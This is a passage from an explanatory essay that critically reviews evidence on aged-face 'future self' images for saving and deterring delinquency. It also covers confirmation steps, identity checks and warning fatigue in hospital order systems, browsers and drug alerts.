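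In the virtual-reality version, participants wore a headset that showed them a copy of the laboratory room. When they turned around, they saw a mirror in which a figure with the aged face copied their movements. They tilted their heads and nodded at it for about a minute. An actor in the virtual room then asked their name, where they came from and what their passion in life was, so that they would identify with the figure.

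Later versions need only an ordinary camera. Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You* describes one that the investment service Merrill Edge put on a public website. Visitors took a webcam photograph and then watched an older version of themselves nod and blink after reading facts about how little Americans save. *Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* reports on a study at a Dutch music festival, where a Snapchat filter aged people's faces live while a three-minute recording asked them to imagine their life as an older adult. Because the recording played at the same time, it is hard to tell what the aged face contributed.

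### Four small studies, one with real payments

Hershfield and colleagues ran four studies. The table gives the number of people in each analysis.

| Study | People | What the comparison group saw | Result, older self against comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | Their own present face, in virtual reality | $172 against $80 of an imagined $1,000 put into a retirement fund |
| 2 | 21 | Someone else's aged face, in virtual reality | 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations more patient on three tasks |
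| 3a | 40 | Their own present face, online | 6.76% against 5.20% of an imagined salary saved |
| 3b | 38 | Their own present face, online, with a fixed neutral expression | 6.17% against 4.41% of an imagined salary saved |

In the first study, students imagined that they had unexpectedly received $1,000 and divided it between a retirement fund, a checking account, an extravagant occasion and something nice for someone special. Those who had met their older self put more than twice as much into the fund. The researchers got p = 0.035 with a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The extra $92 for retirement had to come from the other three options. Hershfield and colleagues don't report which ones, so greater concern for the older self may have partly meant spending less on someone else.

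Only the second study involved real payments, and only in one of its three tasks. Participants made 21 choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger sum after 10 to 75 days. The researchers picked one choice at random and paid a third of the chosen amount, so someone who had chosen $30 in 27 days received $10 in 27 days. The other two tasks were hypothetical. In one, the researchers offered tens of thousands of dollars after 35 to 40 years, and in the other they asked participants how they would like to spread their lifetime spending between their working years and retirement.

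The combined result for the three tasks just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Hershfield and colleagues don't report a separate test for the paid task, but with 21 people, the published averages are too close to differ significantly. The delay was also only a few weeks, which has little to do with being 70.

In the third study, participants moved a slider to set how much of their salary to save, up to 10%, and saw how the choice would affect their income now and in retirement. One group saw their older face, which smiled as savings rose and frowned as they fell. The comparison group saw their present face, which did the opposite. Participants might therefore have just moved the slider to make the face smile. Hershfield and colleagues repeated the study with neutral faces, and the gap in savings between the groups was about as large. The changing expressions came closer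 to a true preview of consequences, since they depicted the result of the choice, but they seem to have added little to the effect.

### What happened when savers used their own money

*The Future Is Now* (Sims, Raposo and colleagues, 2020) tested the pictures outside the laboratory and measured financial knowledge instead of saving. The participants were 106 students in a compulsory course at an American community college, a more economically mixed group than those in the earlier studies. Randomly chosen students saw an older version of themselves, and the rest saw a version at their current age. Those who saw the older version answered more questions correctly on a test of financial knowledge and said "don't know" less often. They were also interested in attending more workshops on long-term subjects such as investing, but the groups did not differ in their interest in workshops on short-term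 subjects such as student aid.

Sims and colleagues found that greater confidence explained the extra correct answers. A picture of an old face can't teach anyone how compound interest works, but the added confidence may have made students readier to use what they already knew. If the test was multiple choice, they may also have guessed more and got some of those guesses right. Neither the test results nor the interest in workshops shows that anyone saved more.

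The largest test took place in Mexico in August 2018. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, randomly divided 48,853 people who had accounts with one pension provider and used a government-backed savings app. Half received eight messages over the month inviting them to see their future self. The messages linked to a page where they could take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years and read a question about how much they wanted to save so that this person could live well. At the same times, the other half received plain reminders to save, which linked straight to the app.

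Curiosity brought in a lot of people. In the selfie group, 45% visited the page, 28% took at least one selfie and 10.5% clicked through to the savings app. Far fewer put in money:

| In August 2018 | Plain reminders | Aged selfie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made any voluntary contribution | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Made recurring contributions | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Made a one-time contribution | 1.5% | 1.7% |
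| One-time contributions per account holder | 45 pesos | 69 pesos |
| All voluntary contributions per account holder | 187 pesos | 221 pesos |

The first two rows are the main outcomes that Robalino and colleagues registered in advance, and neither showed a significant effect. They added one-time contributions afterwards because they thought the figure would be of practical interest, given how few Mexicans save voluntarily. That difference is statistically significant but amounts to 57 people out of more than 24,000, or about one extra contributor for every 120 people who took a selfie. Robalino and colleagues warn that testing so many outcomes may have raised the chance of finding an effect.

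They also report that the selfie group made 54% more in one-time contributions. The increase was 24 pesos (about $1.20) per account holder, with a margin of error from a loss of about 11 pesos to a gain of about 60. When recurring deposits are included, the increase is 18% and isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

Robalino and colleagues claim that a national programme would generate 470 pesos of savings for each peso spent. They get this figure by multiplying the uncertain estimate of 24 pesos by all 2.2 million users of the app and dividing by the low cost of emails and app notifications. They leave out text messages, which cost money but had produced 40% of the first visits to the selfie page. In the trial, the selfie group's extra one-time contributions came to roughly three pesos for each peso spent on software and texts. That could still be worthwhile if the savers did not cut back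 in later months, but the published results cover only August.

A smaller trial in Chile was better designed to show what the picture adds. Kausel, Larach and colleagues (2023) presented an early version at a conference, and the later report is *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned 415 customers of an investment firm to three groups. One saw no mention of a future self, another read a text about it, and the third read the same text and saw an aged picture of themselves. The future-self messages made customers more likely to say they would save, but the effect on the money they invested was modest and short-lived. The summary gives no amounts and doesn't report the picture's effect separately from the text's.

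### Why the laboratory effects were larger

Only some of the laboratory results were larger, in percentage terms, than the 54% rise in one-time contributions in Mexico. Participants who met their older self in the first study put more than twice as much into the imagined retirement fund, but those with the older face in studies 3a and 3b set aside only 30% and 40% more. Still, an extra 1.56% or 1.76% of salary every year would add up to a lot over a career, whereas 24 pesos would hardly change anyone's old age.

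The most obvious explanation for the difference is that laboratory participants gave up nothing by saving imaginary money. In Mexico, average household income was about $240 per person a month, and many savers may have had nothing to spare. Laboratory participants also had to choose an amount before they could finish, while Mexican savers could look at the picture and close the page. Most never saw the picture. If the selfie influenced only people who took one, the share of them making a one-time contribution rose by about 0.8 percentage points, which is four times the overall effect but still small.

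The $1,000 experiment was also small, and answers varied so much that a difference of less than about $84 could not have reached significance, even with the one-tailed test. If meeting the older self really adds $30, most experiments of that size would find no significant effect, and the estimates in the few that did would be nearly three times the true effect or more. Hershfield and colleagues fairly call their results preliminary. The Mexican trial had nearly a thousand times as many people, so its small effects are a better guide to what a pension provider could expect.

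### Cheating and delinquency

People who save too little for the future mainly harm themselves, but several theories in criminology hold that people also commit crimes because the gain is immediate and the punishment is far off. If seeing a vivid image of their older self makes the punishment feel closer, it might also protect potential victims by deterring crime.

*Vividness of the Future Self Predicts Delinquency* (Van Gelder, Hershfield and Nordgren, 2013) reports two experiments. In the first, people wrote a letter to themselves either 20 years or three months in the future. Those who wrote to the more distant self then made fewer delinquent choices in written scenarios. In the second, participants saw either their present or their aged face in a virtual mirror and then took a trivia quiz for a cash bonus. The questions were so hard that hardly anyone could win honestly, but the answers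 were on the last page of the booklet. Participants who had seen their aged face were less likely to claim a high score.

The cheating result is the best evidence here that such a picture changes how people treat someone else, because participants could take real money from the researchers. But it fits the theory poorly. Two of the same researchers later conceded in a paper that cheating on a quiz has no obvious bad consequences for the cheater, and if the older self has nothing to lose, concern for it is no reason to be honest. The older face may have made people think about what sort of person they wanted to become, or they may have behaved better after spending time with someone who looked like a parent. A comparison group that saw a stranger's aged face, as in Hershfield's second study, would have helped to separate these explanations.

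*Friends with My Future Self* (Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues, 2015) studied 133 students aged 16 to 19 at two Dutch schools. At one school, each student became Facebook friends with an account that had their own name and a picture of them made to look 15 years older. Every day for a week, the account sent them a message about their future, such as a request to describe what they would be doing in exactly three years, and they had to reply. At the other school, the account showed each student's present face and asked about their present life. The students reported their misbehaviour in the week before the messages and again a week after they ended.

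Van Gelder and colleagues averaged nine items on a scale where 1 means never. The average fell from 1.27 to 1.23 among students with an older self and rose from 1.36 to 1.40 among the others. The difference between these changes was borderline (p = 0.06). The evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.14) when they included a tenth item, about cheating on tests. They had dropped that item because they didn't know whether both schools had held tests.

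The result looks weaker still when broken down by item. Truancy accounts for about two fifths of the difference, and it changed only at the school without the older selves, where it rose. At the other school, none of the students who finished reported skipping school in either week. The average scores for stealing from a shop, stealing from a person, and hitting or kicking someone did not change at either school. Only damage to other people's property fell slightly among students with an older self. Hardly any students reported stealing in the first place, so the trial had little chance of detecting a reduction. It mostly measured drinking, truancy and vaguely described lapses such as "something you regretted later".

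Assigning whole schools kept students from comparing their accounts, but any event at one school, such as a party or a week of exams, could have produced the difference. Of the 133 students, 87 finished. Boys and students with an older self dropped out more often. Students who had reported more misbehaviour at the start, and so most needed such a programme, were also slightly more likely to drop out.

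Chatbots such as MIT's "Future You" can now play the user's older self in conversation. Being able to ask questions might make the older self more convincing than a daily Facebook message would. But a chatbot also gives advice, which could help even if it didn't seem to come from an older self. To learn whether the persona matters, researchers would have to compare the chatbot with one that gives the same advice without it, and record what people do over the following months.

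The image might also change how people see others who resemble their older self. *Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism* describes an experiment in which some participants looked at an aged picture of themselves and wrote about their later life, including its likely difficulties, while others looked at a current picture and wrote about their present life. The first exercise changed participants' attitudes, reducing prejudice against old people. This effect depends on most young people expecting to reach old age, and a clerk has no similar expectation of becoming a claimant of another race.

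### The image, the novelty and the reminder

The laboratory studies controlled for novelty fairly well. In three of the four studies by Hershfield and colleagues, the comparison group saw their own present face on the same equipment, so the novelty of seeing one's own likeness can't explain the difference between groups. A reminder of old age could explain it, because only one group saw an old face. The second study addressed this by showing everyone an aged face, either their own or someone else's. That study, which had 21 participants, is the only one of the four that isolates the effect of seeing oneself.

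In Mexico, the reverse was true. Both groups received reminders to save for old age, and the Spanish subject line of one plain email urged people to save for their "future self", so a reminder alone can't explain the extra one-time contributions. But only one group had a selfie filter to play with, and invitations that asked "how will you look in old age" drew more first visits than those that promised a message from the future self or a limited-time offer. Robalino and colleagues say the picture may just have made people pay more attention to the decision. They could have tested this by giving some people a cartoon filter, followed by the same question and link.

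Exercises without any picture can also work. The letter writers in van Gelder's first experiment never saw an aged face. UCLA Anderson Review's *Advancing the Study of Using Future-Self Images to Alter Behavior* describes another field study in Mexico, in which about 3% of people who were encouraged to think about their future self signed up for an automated savings account, compared with 1% of the others. The aged selfies failed to increase a similar behaviour, but the customers and offers differed, so this doesn't prove that words work better. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a review of research on imagining future events, cites a study in which the exercise reduced the calories people consumed in a food court.

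Seeing an aged picture of themselves may even make people feel more distant from their future self. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, randomly showed 203 workers in Hong Kong either a current or an aged photograph of themselves. Those who saw the aged one felt more negative emotions towards their future self, and this was associated with feeling less close to it. In Hershfield's last study, by contrast, people who saw the older face felt closer to their future self, though the difference was borderline. Those participants were 18 to 35, while the Hong Kong workers averaged 41 and may have found the wrinkles less amusing.

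These results suggest that the picture mainly gets people's attention, and that much of the remaining effect comes from thinking about the future. Seeing one's own face may also help, but the evidence for that comes from very small samples. A pension provider could start with a written question about the saver's future, which is cheaper than an ageing filter and also reaches people who would never take a selfie.

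## Confirmation steps before a consequential action

The aged selfies seem to have worked mainly by getting people's attention. A confirmation step tries to do the same by adding friction just before the action. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have counted the mistakes such steps prevent and measured the time they take.

In psychology, a *slip* is an action that differs from what the person meant to do. A doctor who orders Mrs Brown's antibiotic while Mr Green's record is open has made a slip, and will want to correct it as soon as she sees Mr Green's name. But people can also cause harm by doing what they meant to do, either because they believe something false or because they accept the harm, and they will say yes if the program asks whether they are sure.

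The four common kinds of friction differ in what they can stop:

| Step | What it can stop | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single click to confirm | Slips that the user recognises at a glance | Slips by users who click without reading |
| A forced delay | The same slips, and some hasty choices | Slips by users who wait without looking; settled intentions |
| Retyping an identifier | Slips in which the user types the details of the person or file they have in mind, and these don't match what is open | Details that the user copies from the screen; false beliefs |
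| A second person's approval | Slips, false beliefs and deliberate harm | Errors that both people share; approval given on trust |

Only the second person can overrule the user, because the other steps leave the decision with someone who is already about to act. In the case of the school in Minab, an officer who had to retype the target's coordinates would have typed the ones in the out-of-date record, and the check would have passed.

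### Hospital trials of identity checks

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians from December 2010 to June 2011, reported in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013). Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the three groups. When clinicians in one group opened the order screen, they saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. Those in another group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen. The third group ordered as usual.

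The researchers counted retract-and-reorder events, the same near misses as in the photograph studies. The single click reduced the odds of these errors by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Retyping reduced them by about 40% (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71), though Columbia University reports 41%. The two intervals don't overlap, so retyping almost certainly prevented more errors than the click.

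It is less clear whether the typing itself made the difference. Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each session, which also gave clinicians longer to notice the wrong name. A comparison group that had to look at the name for 6.6 seconds without typing would have helped separate the two explanations.

A hospital in the Bronx later made emergency staff type the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that wrong-patient orders fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week. Over eight weeks, that is a drop from about 49 errors to 32. These numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the drop, and the hospital had no comparison group. Doctors said that the request made them notice they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything, which suggests that looking matters at least as much as typing.

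The Bronx hospital's alert covered about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it, so a doctor in the wrong record could copy the initials and year of birth and pass the check. Retyping works best when users have to supply the answer from memory or from the patient's wristband.

A check can also block people wrongly. During testing, the software stopped doctors who had misidentified a patient from placing orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. The hospital fixed this quickly, but such a fault could delay urgent treatment.

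*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of a forced delay in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, doctors saw a box for confirming the patient's identity, which they could not close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30% (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch). Green and colleagues still found a fall when they compared the emergency departments with inpatient wards. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its starting level, although other changes in the departments could have contributed by then.

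The 30% reduction is almost twice that from Adelman's single click, which suggests that the delay helps. But the hospitals and screens differed, and Green and colleagues did not assign the delay at random. Doctors looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average, so many took longer than it required. When they found they had the wrong patient, they took 4.9 seconds, less than a second longer than when they had the right one.

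*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* also notes that doctors in Green's study backed out of about 5 in 1,000 ordering sessions because they had chosen the wrong patient. Wrong-patient orders fell by only 0.6 per 1,000 orders. A session can contain several orders, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Many of the doctors who backed out would presumably have noticed the wrong name before ordering anyway. Others may have avoided a mistake they would never have noticed, which the study's count of corrected orders would miss. The number of canceled actions is therefore a poor measure of the errors a confirmation step prevents.

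Checks that make doctors look at the patient's name are suited to the usual cause of wrong-patient orders. *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another* (Green and Adelman, 2016) cites research that traced more than 80% of these orders to frequent switching between patients combined with interruptions. A separate study of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders found that only 3.2% involved patients with similar-sounding names.

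They also describe a case that all of these checks would have missed. A new patient had the same first and last name as an existing patient, and both were 55-year-old men. The receptionist checked the new patient in under the existing patient's record. His doctor ordered a cholesterol test, and the results went to the other man, who phoned to say he hadn't had any blood taken. The doctor could have retyped the patient's initials, sex and age correctly and still been in the wrong record.

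### Limiting clinicians to one open record

If switching between patients causes mix-ups, a hospital could try to make switching harder, for example by limiting clinicians to one open record at a time, a limit that US guidance has since dropped. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues tested this limit in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records and followed them through 4,486,631 ordering sessions.

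Clinicians limited to one open record made a wrong-patient order in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions, compared with 88.0 for those allowed four (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.90 to 1.20). Given that interval, the limit is unlikely to reduce these errors by more than about 10%. This result calls for some caution because clinicians allowed four records completed 66.2% of their sessions with just one open, so the two groups worked more similarly than intended. In emergency departments, however, that share was only 34.5%, and the limit still made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.83 to 1.20). *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* (2020) reports a similar result for 13 other emergency departments.

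Within the group allowed four records, clinicians made more errors when more records were open, but this association largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the setting. Adelman says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups* that having several records open is probably a sign of a busy workplace, where interruptions may cause the errors. A doctor with one record open can still close it, open another, answer a question and forget which patient is on the screen. The limit also made work harder without making anyone check the patient's name. Weatherford and colleagues report that some clinicians got around it by giving orders aloud, which would also have bypassed any check on the screen.

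### A second person's approval

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. Some also have a second person check orders entered on a computer. In an Iranian hospital described in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, a nurse countersigned every order a doctor typed, to catch typing errors and wrong choices from drop-down menus.

As with Arkin's two-key rule, the value of a second check depends largely on whether it is independent. Suppose each of two nurses misses 10% of errors. If they work independently, both will miss only 1%. If the second nurse trusts the first, 10% will still get through, even though the record shows two signatures. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the practice, warns that a documented check may not have been independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among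 the obstacles to double-checking.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 without it. That is one fewer error for about every 1,160 double-checks, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. A later systematic review, cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies it covered hadn't defined or examined how well nurses kept to independent checking.

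Critics of double-checking also say that it spreads responsibility, as Cummings worried about shared decisions to fire a weapon. But if someone intends to do harm, a second person can refuse, and none of the other steps offers that protection. A hospital or an army could reserve second approvals for the few decisions that need this protection and give the second person enough time to examine the case.

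### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if

*p* × *c* × *h* > *k*,

where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* is the catch rate (the share of those that the check stops), *h* is the average harm averted by stopping one, and *k* is the cost of one check. All the users who were doing nothing wrong pay *k* too. Besides their time, it includes any harm from delaying useful actions and from the falling attention that repeated prompts can cause.

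Before the trial of identity checks, clinicians placed about 58 of every 100,000 orders for the wrong patient. Having them retype the patient's identifying details would prevent 41% of these errors, or about 24, while having them confirm the patient's identity with a single click would prevent 16%, or about 9. If the check came before every order, clinicians would retype the details about 4,200 times, or click about 10,800 times, for each error prevented.

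In the trial, though, one check covered a whole session. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) puts the number of orders at 3,281,544, which works out at about 3.6 for each of the 901,776 sessions. This greatly reduces the number of checks:

| | Single click | Retyping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong-patient orders averted per 100,000 orders | 9 | 24 |
| Checks per error averted, with one check per order | 10,800 | 4,200 |
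| Checks per error averted, with one check per session | 3,000 | 1,160 |

At 6.6 seconds each, 1,160 re-entries take about 2.1 hours, compared with 7.7 hours for 4,200. Green and colleagues estimated that their delay took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or roughly 1,290 boxes, for each error it prevented. The delay added only 2.1 minutes to each shift, so it prevented about one error every 43 shifts. Wears (2015) made a similar point in the title of an accompanying editorial, *"Just a few seconds of your time..." at least 130 million times a year*.

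If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, each re-entry costs about 37 cents. Retyping is then worth the 2.1 hours it takes to avert one error if the average averted error would have done more than about $425 worth of harm. If only one in a hundred of those errors would have injured a patient, the average injury would have to cost more than $42,500.

The trials counted near misses, so they can't show how much harm the confirmation steps prevented. Many of the retracted orders would have been fairly harmless. In Green's study, 21% were for medications, according to The Hospitalist, and the rest were for diagnostic procedures, nursing and miscellaneous tasks. But one unnoticed wrong drug could do more harm than hundreds of mistaken blood tests.

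The share of harmful actions also varies widely between workplaces. Among clinicians allowed four open records in the 2019 trial, 185.1 of every 100,000 inpatient sessions contained a wrong-patient order, compared with 8.2 of every 100,000 outpatient sessions. If retyping caught 41% in both settings, preventing one mistaken session would take about 2.4 hours of retyping on a ward and about 55 hours in an outpatient clinic. Yet earlier research cited by Green and Adelman found the highest rate among outpatients, at 85 errors per 100,000 orders, and the lowest in emergency departments, at 43. A hospital should therefore measure its own error rate before deciding where to add a check.

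Some designs reduce errors without adding time to each order, such as a photograph in the banner. Another is a more distinctive temporary name for newborns. A 50-bed newborn intensive care unit had listed all babies awaiting a name as "Babyboy" or "Babygirl" with a surname. After the unit added the mother's first name, so that Babygirl Jackson became Wendysgirl Jackson, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. The reduction was nearly as large as the one from retyping, although this was a before-and-after study without random assignment. Such changes leave fewer errors for a confirmation step to catch, which makes the step harder to justify.

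### Undo as an alternative

An undo button requires no effort from the user until they need it. Hospital ordering systems already offer a kind of undo, because clinicians can cancel an order before anyone carries it out. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of orders in a large health system. Clinicians placed 21.4 million orders and retracted 385,965 of them (1.8%, or more than 1,000 a day) within 30 minutes.

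Many of these retracted orders were probably errors, though not all. Spector and colleagues cite a study in which 66% of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were mistakes. Only 11,537 of the retractions were wrong-patient events. In 112,114 others, clinicians reordered for the same patient and changed a detail such as the dose or frequency. An identity check would not have caught those errors, because the clinician had the right patient.

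Undo depends on the user noticing the mistake in time, without a prompt. The doctor who ordered the cholesterol test had no reason to cancel it, because nothing on her screen looked wrong. Undo also fails once the action has taken effect. A clinician can cancel a blood test before the nurse arrives but cannot take back a drug the patient has swallowed. Neither undo nor a confirmation box restrains people who mean to cause harm.

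Designers can make more actions reversible by holding them briefly after the user has finished. If an email program waits 30 seconds before sending a message, the user can still cancel it and can do other things in the meantime, whereas Green's delay made every doctor wait. Holding an order for an emergency drug would be dangerous, but most emails and many routine orders could wait half a minute.

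Requiring users to retype a name before an action is easier to justify when the action is rare and irreversible. Someone who permanently deletes a customer database once a year needs only a few seconds to type its name, and a single slip could destroy years of records. If the same program asked for the name before every deletion, including deletions of files that the user could restore from the bin, it would take far more of the user's time and protect very little.

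## Why people stop reading warnings

Many warnings soon lose their effect because people get used to clicking them away without reading them. The effect can last longer, though. Wrong-patient orders were still down two years after New York emergency departments added a delayed identity check.

This happens for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Reason | What happens | What should help |
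| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | The user has seen the warning so often that it no longer gets much attention | Showing it less often, changing its look, or making the user handle the part that matters |
| Learned low value | The user notices the warning but expects another false alarm | Removing false alarms |
| Competing goals | The user may believe the warning but wants to finish something | Showing it at a better moment, or offering a safe way to finish |

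The share of warnings that people dismiss isn't enough to determine why they dismiss them, or even whether there is a problem. A clinician who overrides an alert may have a sound medical reason or may have already seen the same message, according to the October 2026 review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*.

### How quickly attention fades

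In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements once a day for five days. Each day, participants saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time by gaining a symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing.

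Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, this number fell by about 0.76 between the first and fourth viewing of a warning. It rose by about 0.37, or roughly half of that drop, by the next day. The changing warnings held attention better during each session and across the week, but attention to them recovered no more overnight than attention to the unchanging ones.

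People who look at a warning less may still obey it, since they need fewer glances to recognise something familiar. Vance and his team therefore ran a second experiment that measured behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps from a store the researchers had built. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on this rule. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

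At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Both groups had the same task and saw the same kinds of permissions, so the changing designs probably account for the 21-point difference, which is about two thirds of the 32-point drop in the first group.

Some of the remaining drop could have occurred because students decided that the rule didn't matter. The apps were actually safe, so those who broke the rule came to no harm. A new background colour would not have changed their minds.

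It is also unclear how long changing the design would keep working. The researchers had 16 designs and switched to a new set of four every four days, so the designs lasted almost exactly as long as the experiment. A software company would have to keep inventing designs or start repeating them.

Showing warnings less often may be a simpler remedy. After a break of a day or more, the odds that a student rejected a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, although the published result is significant at the usual 5% level only with a one-tailed test. But *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. Users may therefore ignore even a rare warning if it resembles the messages they dismiss all day. Changing how the warning looked or how users responded to it reduced this carryover.

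### Making people handle the words that matter

Designers can also make users interact with the part of a warning that varies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft tested this by paying people to dismiss as many nearly identical dialog boxes as they could in five minutes. Partway through, one line of text changed to an instruction to click "No" instead of "Yes". In the first version of the experiment, 14% of those who saw a plain box responded to the change immediately, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had to type the line before they could continue.

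Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), repeated the experiment and added groups who had seen the box only a few times before the text changed. With a plain box, the share of people who responded was about a third as large after heavy repetition as after light repetition. Heavy repetition also weakened some of the designs that made people wait, but not the two designs that forced them to interact with the changing text.

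This may help explain why retyping worked better than a single click in Adelman's hospital trial. But the people dismissing boxes had almost nothing at stake, and the task took minutes. Typing can also become automatic when the text is always the same. An engineer who types "production" before every software release may soon do it without thinking about what the word means.

### What 500 false alarms teach

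Suppose that one in every thousand of a hospital's drug alerts matters. A doctor who has seen 500 of them has probably never seen one that did. The table shows how likely that experience is for different shares of useful alerts:

| Share of alerts that matter | Chance that none of the first 500 matters |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| None | 100% |

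After 500 false alarms in a row, a doctor can reasonably conclude that fewer than 1 in 100 alerts matter. But she can't tell whether it is 1 in 1,000 or none at all, because a run of 500 false alarms is likely in either case. If the rare alert concerns a fatal drug interaction, treating those two rates as the same could kill someone. Her experience may be even more misleading than this, because she may dismiss an alert that mattered and never hear that the patient fell ill at home.

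Now suppose the hospital removes 900 of every 999 false alarms, so that 1 alert in 100 matters. If each alert takes five seconds to read, doctors read for about 8 minutes per alert that matters, instead of 83. But over a period when a doctor used to see 500 alerts, she now sees 50, and the chance that none of them matters is still about 61%. She therefore has no more evidence than before that reading alerts is worthwhile. The hospital would have to supply that evidence, for example by telling doctors about cases in which an alert was right.

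Changing the colour of false alarms would only make doctors look harder at messages they have good reason to ignore. Alhadeff and Blau, writing for the behavioural design group ideas42, report that a major reason people ignore online security warnings is that they believe the warnings aren't worth their attention.

### Browser warnings that people believe

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured what people did when they saw 25.4 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. The table shows how often users continued to the website anyway:

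| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The warnings about harmful software and fake sites are almost always correct, but the identity warning often appears because a legitimate site has set up its security certificate badly. In both browsers, people ignored the identity warning much more often than the others, as we would expect if people learn to ignore warnings that are often wrong. But the warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described, which may also have affected how people responded.

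Chrome's identity warning came in several versions. Users continued past the most common one, which appeared when a certificate came from an untrusted issuer, 81.8% of the time. They continued past the warning for expired certificates, which was about a third as common, 57.4% of the time. About half of those who continued did so within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt take these differences as a sign of warning fatigue, but users could equally have learned which error was usually harmless.

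People ignored Chrome's identity warnings more often than Firefox's, but the 37-point gap exaggerates the effect of design. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and proceeded to another nine times would have ignored 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving identically. Chrome also blocked some important sites instead of letting users decide, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox's picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" probably explain some of the remaining gap.

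### Drug alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software warns clinicians when a drug they order might be dangerous for the patient. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. In many of the studies, reviewers then used patients' records and medical guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate:

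| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Patient's old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are so wide that an average would mean little. Only five of the studies examined whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five reported more harmful drug effects.

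An override can also be appropriate by luck, so a high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that anyone read the alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right about 93% of the time. The share of relevant alerts may have been higher among all alerts, because the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

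Kidney alerts at another hospital had the opposite problem. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. Doctors who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for those who had received fewer. Repetition may have dulled their attention, but doctors who keep prescribing the same drug despite the alert will also receive more alerts. Many of these alerts were worth heeding, so removing them would have been a mistake.

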